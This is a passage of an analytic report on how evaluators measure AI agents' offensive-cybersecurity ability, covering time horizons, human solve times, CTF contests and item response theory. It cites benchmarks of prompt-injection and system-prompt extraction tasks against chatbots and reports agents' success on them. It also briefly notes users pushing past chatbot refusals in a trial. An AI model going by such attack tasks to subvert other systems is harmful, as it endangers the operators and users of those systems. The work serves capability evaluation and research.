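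| Range of task lengths | Correlation of log human time with AI difficulty | Pseudo-R² | Results guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 24 minutes | 0.36 | 0.08 | 64% |
| 22.5 seconds to 96 minutes | 0.61 | 0.24 | 75% |
| 1.4 seconds to 26 hours | 0.84 | 0.52 | 86% |

The agent and its curve are the same in every row. The scores rise because the wider ranges include more tasks that are extremely short or extremely long, which are easy to forecast. The forecast for a ten-minute task is 39% in all three rows, so it is no more useful in the last row than in the first. For tasks near the agent's limit, the relevant measure is the fit on those tasks alone.

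Peters's values of 0.25 to 0.40 are lower than the 0.52 in the last row. His tasks covered as wide a range of solve times but weren't spread evenly across it. About two-thirds were terminal tasks of four minutes or less, and he notes that tasks of more than about ten minutes were scarce. The strongest models' curves therefore depended on a small number of long tasks, which each model attempted only once. He suggests running five attempts per model on a larger set of tasks of an hour or more.

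Pooling also mixes task length with task type. The shortest tasks in the study call for terminal commands, and in some the model only has to choose from four options or fill in a missing word. The longest are all CTFs. If an agent got 95% of the commands and 20% of the CTFs right, regardless of length, human time would not predict success within either group, but a curve fitted to all the tasks would still slope down and have a good pseudo-R². To rule this out, an evaluator has to check whether success also falls with human time within each group.

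Two scoring choices affect the results. Peters gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 zero on all 190 CTFs without testing either model on them. Both would very probably have failed, but the assumed zeros make the curves for these two models, the oldest in the study, fit better than real data might. On the shortest tasks, o4-mini judged whether each terminal command did what was required. It also graded its own answers, which could have contributed to its narrow lead over the larger models. Peters lists errors by the AI grader as a source of noise.

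### Lyptus's curves for early 2026

Lyptus's 2026 study used better human solve times, which professionals calibrated. According to *Import AI 452 scaling laws for cyberwar*, a summary of a newsletter by Jack Clark, the study's models range from GPT-2 to GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Lyptus also used Peters's five benchmarks and added two based on real vulnerabilities, CVE-Bench and CyberGym. CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can exploit known flaws in web applications. CyberGym requires an agent to find a flaw in an unfamiliar open-source program and write an input that triggers it.

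Lyptus Research's study advertisement, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered professionals tasks matched to their skills. Matching makes sense, because a web specialist's time on a binary exploitation task would mostly measure unfamiliarity. But it also means that the human times don't reflect how rare the required skills are. Two tasks can have the same human time even if one needs common skills and the other needs unusual ones, and the second may be much harder for an agent.

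With two million tokens per task, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours. The Decoder reports the study's horizons and doubling times, but not how well human time fitted the results. The ranges of task length in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, if correct, still show what a good or bad fit could mean.

Across all seven benchmarks, the tasks span about 12 doublings, from five seconds to 6.8 hours. Within each benchmark the range is much smaller:

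| Benchmarks | Doublings of human time within each |
|---|---|
| CyBashBench and NL2Bash (terminal commands) | 6 to 7 |
| InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF and *Cybench* | 3 to 3.5 |
| CVE-Bench and CyberGym (real vulnerabilities) | about 1 |

With residuals of three doublings, as in the earlier example, the correlation between log human time and AI difficulty in CyberGym would be only about 0.1, even if human time were as informative there as in every other benchmark. A weak correlation within one benchmark is therefore poor evidence against human time as a predictor. Any strong correlation across all seven benchmarks would come largely from differences between them, which also include format and required skills.

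The study also has few tasks that its best models should find very hard. The longest task, at 6.8 hours, is only 1.1 doublings above Opus 4.6's horizon, and a curve with a slope of 0.6 would give the model a 34% chance of solving it. All the tasks longer than the horizon come from four benchmarks: CVE-Bench, CyberGym, NYU CTF and *Cybench*. If agents find one of those benchmarks easier than expected from its human solve times, the horizons of the best models rise.

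CVE-Bench may be such a case. Peters cites OpenAI's result that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 80% of it on the first attempt in November 2025. In Lyptus's sample, CVE-Bench tasks take people between 2.4 and 4.6 hours. The curve for GPT-5.3 Codex, a newer model, predicts only about 50% success on a task in the middle of that range. OpenAI's set-up may have been more generous, or Lyptus may have selected harder tasks from the benchmark. It may also be that CVE-Bench as a whole has a negative residual, so a curve fitted to all seven benchmarks underestimates success on this one.

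A held-out test could distinguish between these explanations. An evaluator would fit the curve to the other six benchmarks, forecast the results on CVE-Bench, and compare the forecast with the model's results under the same budget and scaffold. If the model did much better than forecast, human solve time would be misleading for this type of task. If it did about as well as forecast, the 80% would be better explained by OpenAI's set-up or the selection of tasks.

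### When agents solve the longest tasks

The newest models fail too rarely in AISI's May 2026 results, the opposite of the problem with the first *Cybench* results. The longest task in AISI's narrow suite, the self-contained tasks it uses for time horizons, takes an expert 12 hours. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even under the token cap that limited GPT-5.5 on one of them.

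A horizon is hard to estimate from results like these because evaluators calculate it from how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of attempts at 15-minute tasks and 85% at 12-hour tasks. A success curve through those two points gives an 80% horizon of about 37 hours. If the agent instead succeeds in 90% of attempts at the 12-hour tasks, the 80% horizon becomes about 800 hours. With six long tasks and five attempts at each, that difference of five percentage points amounts to one or two attempts. If success doesn't fall at all, the curve is flat and there is no horizon.

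AISI estimates the uncertainty in its time horizons by randomly resampling its tasks and runs 1,000 times and recalculating the horizon each time. For Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the resulting ranges have very high upper ends. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a chart of AISI's horizons whose axis runs to four days, eight times the length of the longest task. AISI says its tasks are too short to show how sharply these models' reliability would fall on longer ones.

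Six tasks is also a small sample. If a model always or never solves any given task, repeated attempts add little information, and the number of different tasks it solves matters more. A model that could solve only 61% of all comparable long tasks would still solve all six in a random sample one time in 20. Mythos Preview's perfect score therefore shows that it can do a good share of the tasks of this length, but not that it would succeed at nearly all of them.

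AISI could still calculate a horizon for Mythos Preview under the cap, so the model must have failed some attempts. It failed none on the six longest tasks, so all its failures were on tasks that take experts less than eight hours. In an earlier AISI test, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* (2026). Since the model fails about a quarter of its attempts at expert-level tasks but none at the longest ones, something other than length makes tasks difficult for it.

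The April and May results are hard to compare because AISI tested a newer version of the model in May and may also have used a different selection of tasks or a different token budget. The May failures could also have been mostly on tasks that take humans several hours, in which case success would still decline with human time over most of the range. AISI would have to publish success rates for each task to settle this.

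Evaluators can also grade tasks by judgement alone. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* sorts private tasks into difficulty tiers and averages the success of the leading models in each tier. It found steady improvement on the easy and medium tiers over 18 months. Averages like these can show that agents find one tier harder than another, but they can hide an easy-tier task that agents never solve or a hard-tier task that they always solve.

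AISI has good evidence that its trend over time is stable. In February 2026 it estimated that 80% horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's software results imply 4.2 months, and Lyptus found 5.7 months for models since 2024. But these estimates mostly measure how fast models improve. The doubling time would be the same if every human time in a suite were too short by the same factor, or if human time predicted success on individual tasks poorly but the models' total scores kept rising at the same rate.

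Longer tasks would provide more failures for fitting the success curves, but agents are also starting to solve most of the tasks in the alternatives. *Feyospace-v1* reports CyberGym scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5 Cyber and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. The CyberGym tasks in Lyptus's sample take people between 2.8 and 6.5 hours. AISI's simulated networks require longer and more varied work, but AISI had only two of them in May 2026, so it didn't use them to estimate horizons. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run on a newer network, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. This separates the older model from the two newer ones, but fitting a success curve requires results from many tasks of different lengths.

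## Tasks on which people and agents differ most

A success curve averages over tasks of the same length, so it can't show which tasks people and agents differ on. That requires results for individual tasks, which *AIRTBench* provides for exercises in attacking AI systems. Many of these require writing a message that makes a chatbot break its instructions, a technique called prompt injection. The company Dreadnode ran 12 models from the first half of 2025 or earlier on 70 tasks, usually ten times each. For 27 tasks, it also reports how many people tried, how many succeeded and how long the successful ones took on average.

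### Slow for people, easy for agents

The table lists some of those 27 tasks, from the shortest human time to the longest. The last column is the average of the 12 models' success rates.

| Task | People who solved it | Average human time (hours) | Agents' average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| canadianeh | 10 of 26 | 5.9 | 40% |
| extractor | 212 of 768 | 18.7 | 0.8% |
| puppeteer1 | 117 of 146 | 21.2 | 71% |
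| bear4 | 148 of 180 | 41.6 | 71% |
| extractor2 | 99 of 444 | 49.9 | 0% |
| puppeteer3 | 41 of 81 | 73.3 | 5% |
| popcorn | 10 of 26 | 77.3 | 0% |
| puppeteer4 | 44 of 73 | 80.2 | 2.5% |
| mumble | 14 of 26 | 128.2 | 45% |
| turtle | 4 of 69 | 1,296.5 | 2.5% |
| brig2 | 2 of 39 | 2,099.3 | 0% |
| brig1 | 5 of 90 | 2,439.9 | 0% |

Judged by success rate, bear4 is easy for both groups, since most people solved it and nine of the 12 models did so in at least 80% of their runs. The solve times differ greatly, at an average of 41.6 hours for people and only about a minute for models, but the human average may be mostly idle time. If 140 of the 148 human solvers had needed one hour and the other eight had come back to the task after a month, the average would still be about 41 hours.

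Across all 27 tasks, the share of people who failed a task predicts AI difficulty better than average human time does. Its rank correlation with AI difficulty is 0.83, compared with 0.59 for average time. Noise from idle time probably explains part of the gap.

People's solve times add some information beyond their success rates. For both canadianeh and popcorn, 10 of the 26 people who tried succeeded, but popcorn took the solvers 13 times as long, and no agent ever solved it.

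Mumble is a better example than bear4 of a task that is slow for people and easy for agents. Mumble and puppeteer3 are both prompt injection tasks. About half the people who tried them succeeded, and mumble took them longer. The agents averaged 45% on mumble but only 5% on puppeteer3, and four of the strongest models solved mumble in at least 80% of their runs. Only 26 people tried mumble, so its human figures are rough.

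The tasks that take people longest are mostly hard for agents too. The four with the longest human times are brig1, brig2, turtle and probe. Agents succeeded in only four of about 460 runs on these tasks, and three of those successes were on turtle.

RAND's two studies give a clearer example of tasks that were hard for people and easy for agents. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 novices and technically trained people, none of them security experts. Half could use chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Everyone attempted three multi-stage attack exercises, and almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without a chatbot.

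RAND then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Its supervisors only had to deal with processes that hung. At least one attempt had a head start, because the model used what a different model had left on the target system.

No experts took part, so this result doesn't show that agents find the exercises easier than experts do. An expert might also need less than an hour. The agent also had newer models and could act without a person in between, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. Removing the person may matter a great deal. In the trial, half the people with chatbot access met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* also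 found that players' poor prompts and missing context often limited what teams achieved with a chatbot. The best autonomous agent beat all but one of the human teams in that contest.

### Why agents find some slow tasks easy

One proposed cause is that models remember techniques that people have to look up or work out. This can help models even on tasks they haven't seen. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* tested 12 set-ups, combining four agents with three Claude models, on 17 new tasks. About half the human teams failed to solve one cryptography task, but nine of the 12 set-ups solved it. Eleven of the set-ups solved a logic task, compared with 44% of human teams.

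New tasks can still rely on old weaknesses, so the agents in these results may have used techniques they remembered. But knowing a technique doesn't guarantee success. *AIRTBench* has six prompt injection tasks that all involve getting a secret from a chatbot, each with different safeguards. The agents' average success rate ranges from 50% on the first to 11% on the last. People took an average of 85 hours on the first and 33 on the last, so ranking these two tasks by human time also gives the wrong order of difficulty for agents.

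Agents also read and write code much faster than people, which should help most on tasks that are mainly code. The time and money spent in the 17-task study only partly fit this expectation. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 averaged 3 minutes and $0.29 per cryptography task, but 19 minutes and $4.49 per reverse engineering task, although both kinds of task involve code. The researchers explain that the cryptography tasks amounted to reading a file, then writing and running a script, while reverse engineering needed several tools and many dependent steps. An agent's speed therefore seems to help most when it can script the whole task and see immediately whether the script worked.

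The evidence that agents benefit from tireless enumeration, or trying possibilities long after a person would give up, is weaker than it might seem. Successful runs in *AIRTBench* took 19 messages on average. Failed runs took 186, because the evaluators made agents continue to the limit of 100 steps, so most of the persistence was in runs that achieved nothing. Anthropic saw the same pattern when it entered its Claude models in seven competitions during 2025. In one contest for technology companies, Claude solved 13 of 30 tasks in the first hour and only two more over the next two days.

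The models of early 2025 usually solved a task quickly or not at all, but there were exceptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet submitted 71 wrong flags before it solved one data-analysis task in *AIRTBench*, and it tried at least 15 approaches to the turtle task before one worked. Persistence may matter more now, since AISI found that recent models gain the most from larger token budgets.

### Looking for tasks that are quick for people and hard for agents

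Good examples of tasks that are quick for people but difficult for agents are harder to find. In *AIRTBench*, the five tasks that people solved fastest took them between half an hour and 11.5 hours. Agents did not consistently fail any of these tasks, and their average success rates ranged from 27% to 73%.

The sixth quickest is extractor, which asks the solver to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. It took people 18.7 hours, slightly less than puppeteer1, but the agents solved it only once in about 115 runs, while they averaged 71% on puppeteer1. Dreadnode had graded both as easy. Again, extractor looks harder from the share of people who solved it (28%, against 80% for puppeteer1) but not from the time they took. Agents fall furthest behind people on puppeteer4, which 60% of people solved and the agents solved in three of about 115 runs. It isn't a quick task, though, since it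 took people 80 hours on average.

In March 2025, Hack The Box and Palisade ran a contest with 20 cryptography and reverse engineering tasks. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), five of the eight AI teams solved 19 tasks, and none solved the last one. This failure has been much discussed, but it is a good example of a difference between people and agents only if people solved the task quickly, and neither Hack The Box nor Anthropic, which had entered Claude, reports how long people took.

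Anthropic reports that only about 14% of participating human teams solved the last task, the lowest share for any task. Hack The Box counts about 150 active human teams, of which 19 solved all 20 tasks. If both figures refer to the same teams, about 21 solved the last task, and nearly all of those also solved every other task. The last task seems to have been the hardest for both people and agents.

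Some of the AI teams also didn't use all the time available. *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) describes an agent, also called CAI, that solved 19 tasks and came first among the AI teams. Its developers stopped it after three hours of the 48-hour contest.

The clearest case of an agent failing at something trivial for people comes from a network defence contest, not a CTF task. One server played an animated aquarium, drawn in text characters, whenever anyone logged on. A person would ignore it, but the animation filled Claude's context, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. The software then summarised that text for a fresh copy of the model, but the new copy had no record that it was trying to log on. Anthropic says that Claude never got into that server.

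### What stops the agents

Despite the aquarium example, pictures alone don't make a task hard for agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 47.5% of runs on the *AIRTBench* tasks that involve fooling image-recognition systems, about the same as its overall 46.9%. Code can treat a picture as a grid of numbers, so the agent doesn't have to look at it. No model solved either of the two tasks involving sound, but two tasks are too few to conclude much from.

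Graphical programs cause a different difficulty. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* describes a reverse engineering task in which a program opened a window and asked for a password. The commercial agent's environment had no display, so the program wouldn't start, and the agent spent its entire budget trying to fix that. A person then told it to read the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and prompted it to inspect more of the code. With that help, the agent found the flag. The agent could evidently do most of the analysis, and the human players presumably had screens, so much of the difference in difficulty came from the agent's environment.

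Hack The Box suggests that the unsolved task in the March 2025 contest was hard for AI agents because it required live debugging, which means inspecting a program's memory as it runs. It argues that agents read code but don't run it, which can't be true of agents in general, because CAI and Claude could both run commands in that contest. Hack The Box also suggests that heavily disguised code was an obstacle, and later in the same article blames the format of the data. It admits that these are guesses. Giving the same agents the task with a working debugger, and then with the disguise removed, could test the first two.

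Trouble keeping track of what has already happened is a better-supported cause. It applies to the aquarium case and to the web tasks that agents failed because their tools couldn't maintain an interactive session. In the 17-task study, agents also returned repeatedly to the same wrong idea. Agents using Claude Haiku 3.5 often reread the task and started again, losing their progress. In another network-defence contest, Claude summarised its notes so many times that it ended up writing philosophical reflections instead of working.

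The effect of misleading clues is difficult to test. *AIRTBench* contains deliberate trick questions, but its list of tasks doesn't mark them. The number of wrong flags could indicate how readily agents accept a false answer, but it doesn't track overall success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 had the two highest success rates, and they submitted 13.8 and 1.7 wrong flags per run, respectively. Agents faced little penalty for submitting a wrong flag, so many of these were probably guesses.

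### Categories give conflicting answers

Published comparisons contradict one another on how AI difficulty varies by CTF category. Tasks within a category tend to demand the same kind of work, so if features like those above determined AI difficulty, the categories should be at least a rough guide to it.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared CAI with the fastest person or team on each of 54 exercises and added up the times in each category. They used the best combination of model and agent design for each exercise, and people sometimes helped CAI. The next table lists their ratios alongside the results of the 12 set-ups on the 17 new tasks.

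| Category | Human time divided by CAI's time (early 2025) | Successes by the 12 Claude set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Forensics | 938 | 21 of 48 |
| Reverse engineering | 774 | 6 of 36 |
| Web | 56 | 5 of 24 |
| Binary exploitation | 0.77 | not a separate category |
| Cryptography | 0.47 | 18 of 36 |

CAI was slower than people at cryptography but hundreds of times faster at reverse engineering. The Claude set-ups, however, did best at cryptography and worst at reverse engineering, which was the only category where human teams did better than the agents.

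Speed and success rate are different measures, so the two columns could both be right. But most of the conflict comes from a few human times. In reverse engineering, one task that Hack The Box rated very easy has a human time of 4 days and 19 hours, which is 99.7% of the human total for the category. Without it, the speed ratio drops from 774 to about 2.4. In forensics, two very easy tasks make up 98% of the human time. Their recorded times are both about 55 hours and differ by exactly one minute, which suggests that they measure something other than work on the tasks, such as a wait before anyone began. Without these two tasks, the ratio drops from 938 to about 21.

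The low ratios are just as fragile. CAI was faster than the best human on five of the six Hack The Box cryptography tasks. People come out ahead in cryptography only because the remaining exercises add exactly 9,000 seconds to CAI's total and exactly 3,600 to the human total. For binary exploitation, the category totals only add up if they include most of the time spent on 11 "machines", which are whole computers that the solver has to break into over several steps. Without the machines, the ratio rises from 0.77 to about 10.

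*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless repeats the original ratios and explains them by what each category demands. It attributes the high ratios to agents' pattern recognition and systematic enumeration, and the low ones to their lack of mathematical insight and creativity. Agents may have these strengths and weaknesses, but the ratios are poor evidence for them.

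CAI was faster than the first human solver on 15 of 18 self-contained Hack The Box tasks, but on only one of the 11 machines. It broke into all 11, but took 27 hours in total, against 16 for the first human solvers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues add that people compete much harder on machines, which makes those human times more realistic. Part of the difference between the two kinds of exercise therefore comes from how hard people were competing.

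Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares success rates instead of speed. It covers 120 AI teams and 958 human teams that attempted at least one of the 36 tasks in NeuroGrid, a three-day contest in November 2025. The tasks spanned nine domains and four difficulty levels. The AI teams chose their own tools and worked under human supervision, so the results describe people working with agents. For each task, Hack The Box divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams', then averaged these ratios.

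The AI teams solved tasks at 3.2 times the human rate overall. Their advantage in success was smallest in forensics, at 1.68 times the human rate, although forensics was CAI's best category by speed. It was largest in secure coding, which involves writing or repairing code to make it safe, at 5.15 times. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratios were 2.09 in coding and 2.17 in reversing, both above those teams' average of 1.69. Hack The Box nevertheless describes agents and people as near parity in these two domains, and says this is because the domains need creativity.

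The ratio rose from 2.40 on very easy tasks to 3.89 on medium ones, then fell to 2.97 on hard ones. Hack The Box reads the fall as a limit on what AI can do. However, every AI team failed the same three of the 36 tasks, and a few zeros can pull down an average of ratios. If each level had nine tasks and all three failures were on hard ones, the AI teams' average ratio on the other six hard tasks would be about 4.5, higher than at any other level. In that case, the AI teams would have struggled with three particular tasks rather than with hard tasks in general. The best human team solved all 36 tasks, and the best AI team solved 32.

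A ratio above one also doesn't show whether the two groups find different tasks hard. The AI teams' solve rate fell from 42.6% on very easy tasks to 20.1% on easy ones, and the human teams' rate fell from 19.1% to 5.9%. The odds of a solve fell by a factor of about three for the AI teams and nearly four for the human teams, so the increase in difficulty was similar for both groups. Much of the overall gap may come from who took part, since more than half of the human teams that tried a task never solved one.

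Both publishers have a commercial interest in these results. Hack The Box sells training for people and AI agents, and Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, sells related security products. Their findings are also not fully independent, because CAI won NeuroGrid's $50,000 prize and many of CAI's human times come from Hack The Box.

### Which differences survive newer models

The 17-task study ran the same commercial agent with three increasingly strong models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. The agent solved none, one and two of the three reverse engineering tasks, respectively, and none, one and both of the two web tasks. These are single attempts at very few tasks, but they suggest that agents' weaknesses in reverse engineering and web tasks were already shrinking during 2025.

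The agent made less progress on a mixed group of five tasks that included hardware, coding and searches of public information. It solved one with Haiku 3.5 and two with each of the stronger models. Two of the other agents also solved two with each of the stronger models. According to the study, physical hardware limits what agents can do on their own.

Physical access may be the most lasting difference between people and agents, but evaluators often remove it from the comparison. Dreadnode left a task out of *AIRTBench* because it needed hardware the agents couldn't reach. In one of Anthropic's network-defence contests, the human teams had to protect devices such as security cameras, but Claude didn't have to. A benchmark limited to command-line tasks will make people and agents look more alike than they are.

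The evidence on the extractor tasks and popcorn is too old to show whether people and agents still differ on them. The models that failed these tasks date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the exercises that nearly everyone in RAND's trial failed show how quickly such a result can change. Rerunning these few tasks with current models would cost little.

Agents still had trouble with long chains of steps in the first half of 2026. Models that solved AISI's longest single-skill tasks nearly every time, with 2.5 million tokens per task, completed its simulated networks in only some runs, even with up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many. Small error rates at each step could explain this without any particular weakness in combining steps. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete a 30-step attack in only about 40% of runs. Human success would also fall with the number of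 steps, unless people are better at noticing and repairing their mistakes. GPT-6 Astra later succeeded in every completed run on a newer AISI network, so the difference has at least narrowed.

Competitors increasingly use agents, so a solve time from a recent competition may no longer be a purely human time. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 contest for companies had registered an agent. The median solve came 13.8 hours into the contest, compared with 26 hours two years earlier, and 15 teams solved everything, up from two. The tasks and teams also changed, so it's unclear from these figures how much of the difference was due to AI. If agents speed up the tasks they find easy but not the others, solve times will move closer to AI difficulty, and the mismatch will seem to shrink even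 if unaided people find the tasks as hard as before.

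## Giving each task separate difficulty values for people and agents

A success rate depends on both how hard the task is and who tried it. Stronger models would have raised the averages in *AIRTBench* without any change to the tasks. Human solve rates have the same problem when beginners attempt some tasks and only experienced competitors attempt others. Item response theory (IRT) separates the two factors by using a single table of successes and failures to estimate an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each task. IRT comes from educational testing, where exams such as the SAT use it to keep scores comparable.

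### Ability and difficulty

The simplest version is the one-parameter model, or Rasch model. It gives a test-taker's chance of success as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the task's difficulty. (In the success curve, b was the slope, but from here on it means difficulty.) The chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. It drops to 27% when ability is one unit lower and 12% when it is two units lower. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

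A fitting program starts from rough values and adjusts all the abilities and difficulties together until the observed results are as probable as possible. If every agent tries every task, two tasks with the same number of successes get the same difficulty. If different agents try different tasks, the model accounts for the agents' abilities, so a task that strong agents solve half the time gets a higher difficulty than one that weak agents solve half the time.

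*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted this model to 11 current agents, each of which made four attempts at 250 security tasks. Each task involves finding and repairing weaknesses planted in real software. On the task of median difficulty, the model predicts a 77% chance of success for the four strongest agents, which include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 61% for the two in the middle tier, and 42% for the remaining five. In the model's units, the abilities of these tiers are 1.2 above, 0.4 above and 0.3 below the median difficulty. On a task two units harder than the median, their predicted chances fall to 31%, 17% and 9%. Sixty-six tasks have an estimated difficulty above the ability of the strongest agent. No people attempted the tasks, so these difficulties apply only to agents.

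### Discrimination

The one-parameter model assumes that success rises with ability equally fast on every task. The two-parameter model drops that assumption:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The new value a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger agents from weaker ones. With a discrimination of 2, an agent one unit above the task's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and an agent one unit below it succeeds 12% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the same two agents succeed 62% and 38% of the time. A discrimination near zero means ability hardly affects the result. That could happen on a security task if stronger models know more but also refuse more often. *CWE-bench*, for example, counts an attempt as a failure when the model's provider declines the request.

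The success curve behind time horizons is a special case of this formula, where b is the base-2 logarithm of the task's human solve time, θ is the base-2 logarithm of the agent's 50% time horizon, and a is the slope per doubling. Kwa et al. and Peters therefore set every task's difficulty in advance from human time and used agents' results only to estimate the horizons and slopes.

Setting difficulty from human time works with a single agent, and it gives a difficulty to any task with a human time, even one that no agent has solved. But two 30-minute tasks must then have the same difficulty. If agents always solve one and never solve the other, the only effect is a flatter curve. Evaluators can instead estimate each task's difficulty from agents' results alone, then compare the estimates with human time. This shows which tasks are harder or easier for agents than expected from their human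 times, but it requires results from many agents.

### Two difficulties for one task

The fullest design also estimates human difficulty from people's results. It is easiest to write in log-odds, the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), because the one-parameter model then becomes a subtraction:

log-odds that a person succeeds = θ(person) − b_H(task)

log-odds that an agent succeeds = θ(agent) − b_A(task)

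Each task now has a human difficulty b_H and an agent difficulty b_A. The difference b_A − b_H measures differential item functioning, which occurs when a task is harder for one group than for another of equal overall ability. A positive value means the task is harder for agents.

This design leaves "equal overall ability" between people and agents undefined. If every agent's ability and every task's agent difficulty rise by 1, the differences between them stay the same, so the model predicts the same results, but b_A − b_H rises by 1 for every task. This is an identification problem, so more data can't determine which version is right. The people's results don't help, because no test-taker belongs to both groups.

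An evaluator has to add an assumption. They could choose anchor tasks and assume they are equally difficult for people and agents, or impose a constraint, such as setting the average difference over all the tasks to zero. The choice can completely change the conclusion, as eight of the *AIRTBench* tasks show. The last three columns give a rough estimate of b_A − b_H from the two groups' overall success rates.

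| Task | People who solved it | Agents' average success | Difference, average set to zero | Difference, canadianeh as anchor | Difference, puppeteer4 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| canadianeh | 38% | 40% | −1.7 | 0 | −4.1 |
| mumble | 54% | 45% | −1.3 | +0.4 | −3.7 |
| puppeteer1 | 80% | 71% | −1.2 | +0.6 | −3.6 |
| bear4 | 82% | 71% | −1.0 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| turtle | 6% | 2.5% | −0.8 | +0.9 | −3.2 |
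| puppeteer3 | 51% | 5% | +1.3 | +3.0 | −1.1 |
| extractor | 28% | 0.8% | +2.2 | +3.9 | −0.2 |
| puppeteer4 | 60% | 2.5% | +2.4 | +4.1 | 0 |

With the average set to zero, five tasks are easier for agents and three are harder. With canadianeh as the anchor, the other seven are all harder for agents, and with puppeteer4 as the anchor, the other seven are all easier. The three columns fit the results equally well, and the gap between any two tasks is the same in each. For example, agents succeeded in 2.5% of runs on both turtle and puppeteer4, while 6% of people solved turtle and 60% solved puppeteer4. The gap between these two tasks is 3.2 units in every column.

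These figures are cruder than an IRT fit. They leave out tasks that no agent solved, because a success rate of zero has no finite log-odds. They also treat everyone who tried a task as equally able, although 768 people tried extractor and only 26 tried canadianeh. If many of the 768 were beginners, extractor is easier for people than you would conclude from their 28% success rate, and the true difference between people and agents on it is larger. Correcting for this would require each person's record across several tasks.

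Test designers often use a statistical method to find anchors. They assume that every question works the same way for both groups, drop the questions that fit this assumption worst, and repeat. The method is reliable when only a few questions work differently for the two groups. With people and agents, most tasks may work differently, in which case the remaining anchors may not be neutral. Setting the average difference to zero is easier to defend, as long as readers interpret each difference relative to the rest of the suite. If an evaluator added 20 tasks that agents can solve with a simple script, every other task would then appear harder for agents.

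Joint scales for people and models exist in other fields. *AUDITA* (Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues, 2026) used IRT to place human quiz players and 18 models on one ability scale for questions about audio clips. On questions with free-form answers, people averaged 32% and the models less than 9%, and the fitted abilities were about three units apart. A single ability scale assumes that each question is equally difficult for both groups, so any handicap that affects the models on every question counts as low ability. The multiple-choice results suggest that the models had such a handicap. They averaged 15.65%, while guessing among the four options would score 25%, so some of them were probably failing to give a usable answer. A scaffold that handicaps agents on every security task would likewise lower their fitted ability.

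The two-parameter model adds another ambiguity, because doubling every agent ability and difficulty and halving every discrimination gives the same predictions. The fit therefore also needs a rule that sets the spread of the scale. If a task's discrimination differs between people and agents, one number can't describe the gap in difficulty between them. The task may be much harder for weak agents than for weak people, but no harder for strong agents than for strong people.

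### When the human data are times

Security datasets more often record how long people took than how many failed, so the human half of the design needs a model of time. A common choice is the lognormal response-time model:

ln T = λ − τ + ε

T is the time a person takes, λ (lambda) is how much time the task requires, τ (tau) is how fast the person works, and ε is random variation with a bell-shaped distribution. As in the Rasch model, a task value minus a person value predicts the result. The model can separate slow tasks from slow people if the same people attempt several tasks.

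The lognormal model can also use attempts that ran out of time. In the earlier example of a 12-hour task with a four-hour limit, one expert in ten finished, and averaging the successful times gave about 2 hours 40 minutes. The model also includes the nine who needed more than four hours. Since only one in ten finished within the limit, it estimates the typical time at three times the limit, or 12 hours. This assumes that the other nine would have finished eventually. If some lacked a skill the task requires, more time would not have helped, and the model should treat their attempts as failures.

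First solve times need a different correction because each is the fastest of many solve times. An evaluator who knows how many solvers a competition had can scale the recorded time up, by much more if there were 300 than if there were three.

A single human completion time can't show whether the task was long, the person was slow or the attempt went badly. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, says that properly estimating success at a given true task length requires a model of the human times. It says that METR's public data, with one time per task, provides little information for fitting such a model.

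When people's successes and times are both available, a task has two human difficulty values, b_H from successes and λ from times, and the two can rank tasks differently. Equal shares of people solved canadianeh and popcorn in *AIRTBench*, but popcorn took them much longer, so the two tasks have about the same b_H and very different λ. An evaluator who compares agents with people has to say which value the comparison uses. Time also has no natural conversion into log-odds, so comparing λ with b_A requires fitting a line between them.

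### How BRIDGE converts difficulty into minutes

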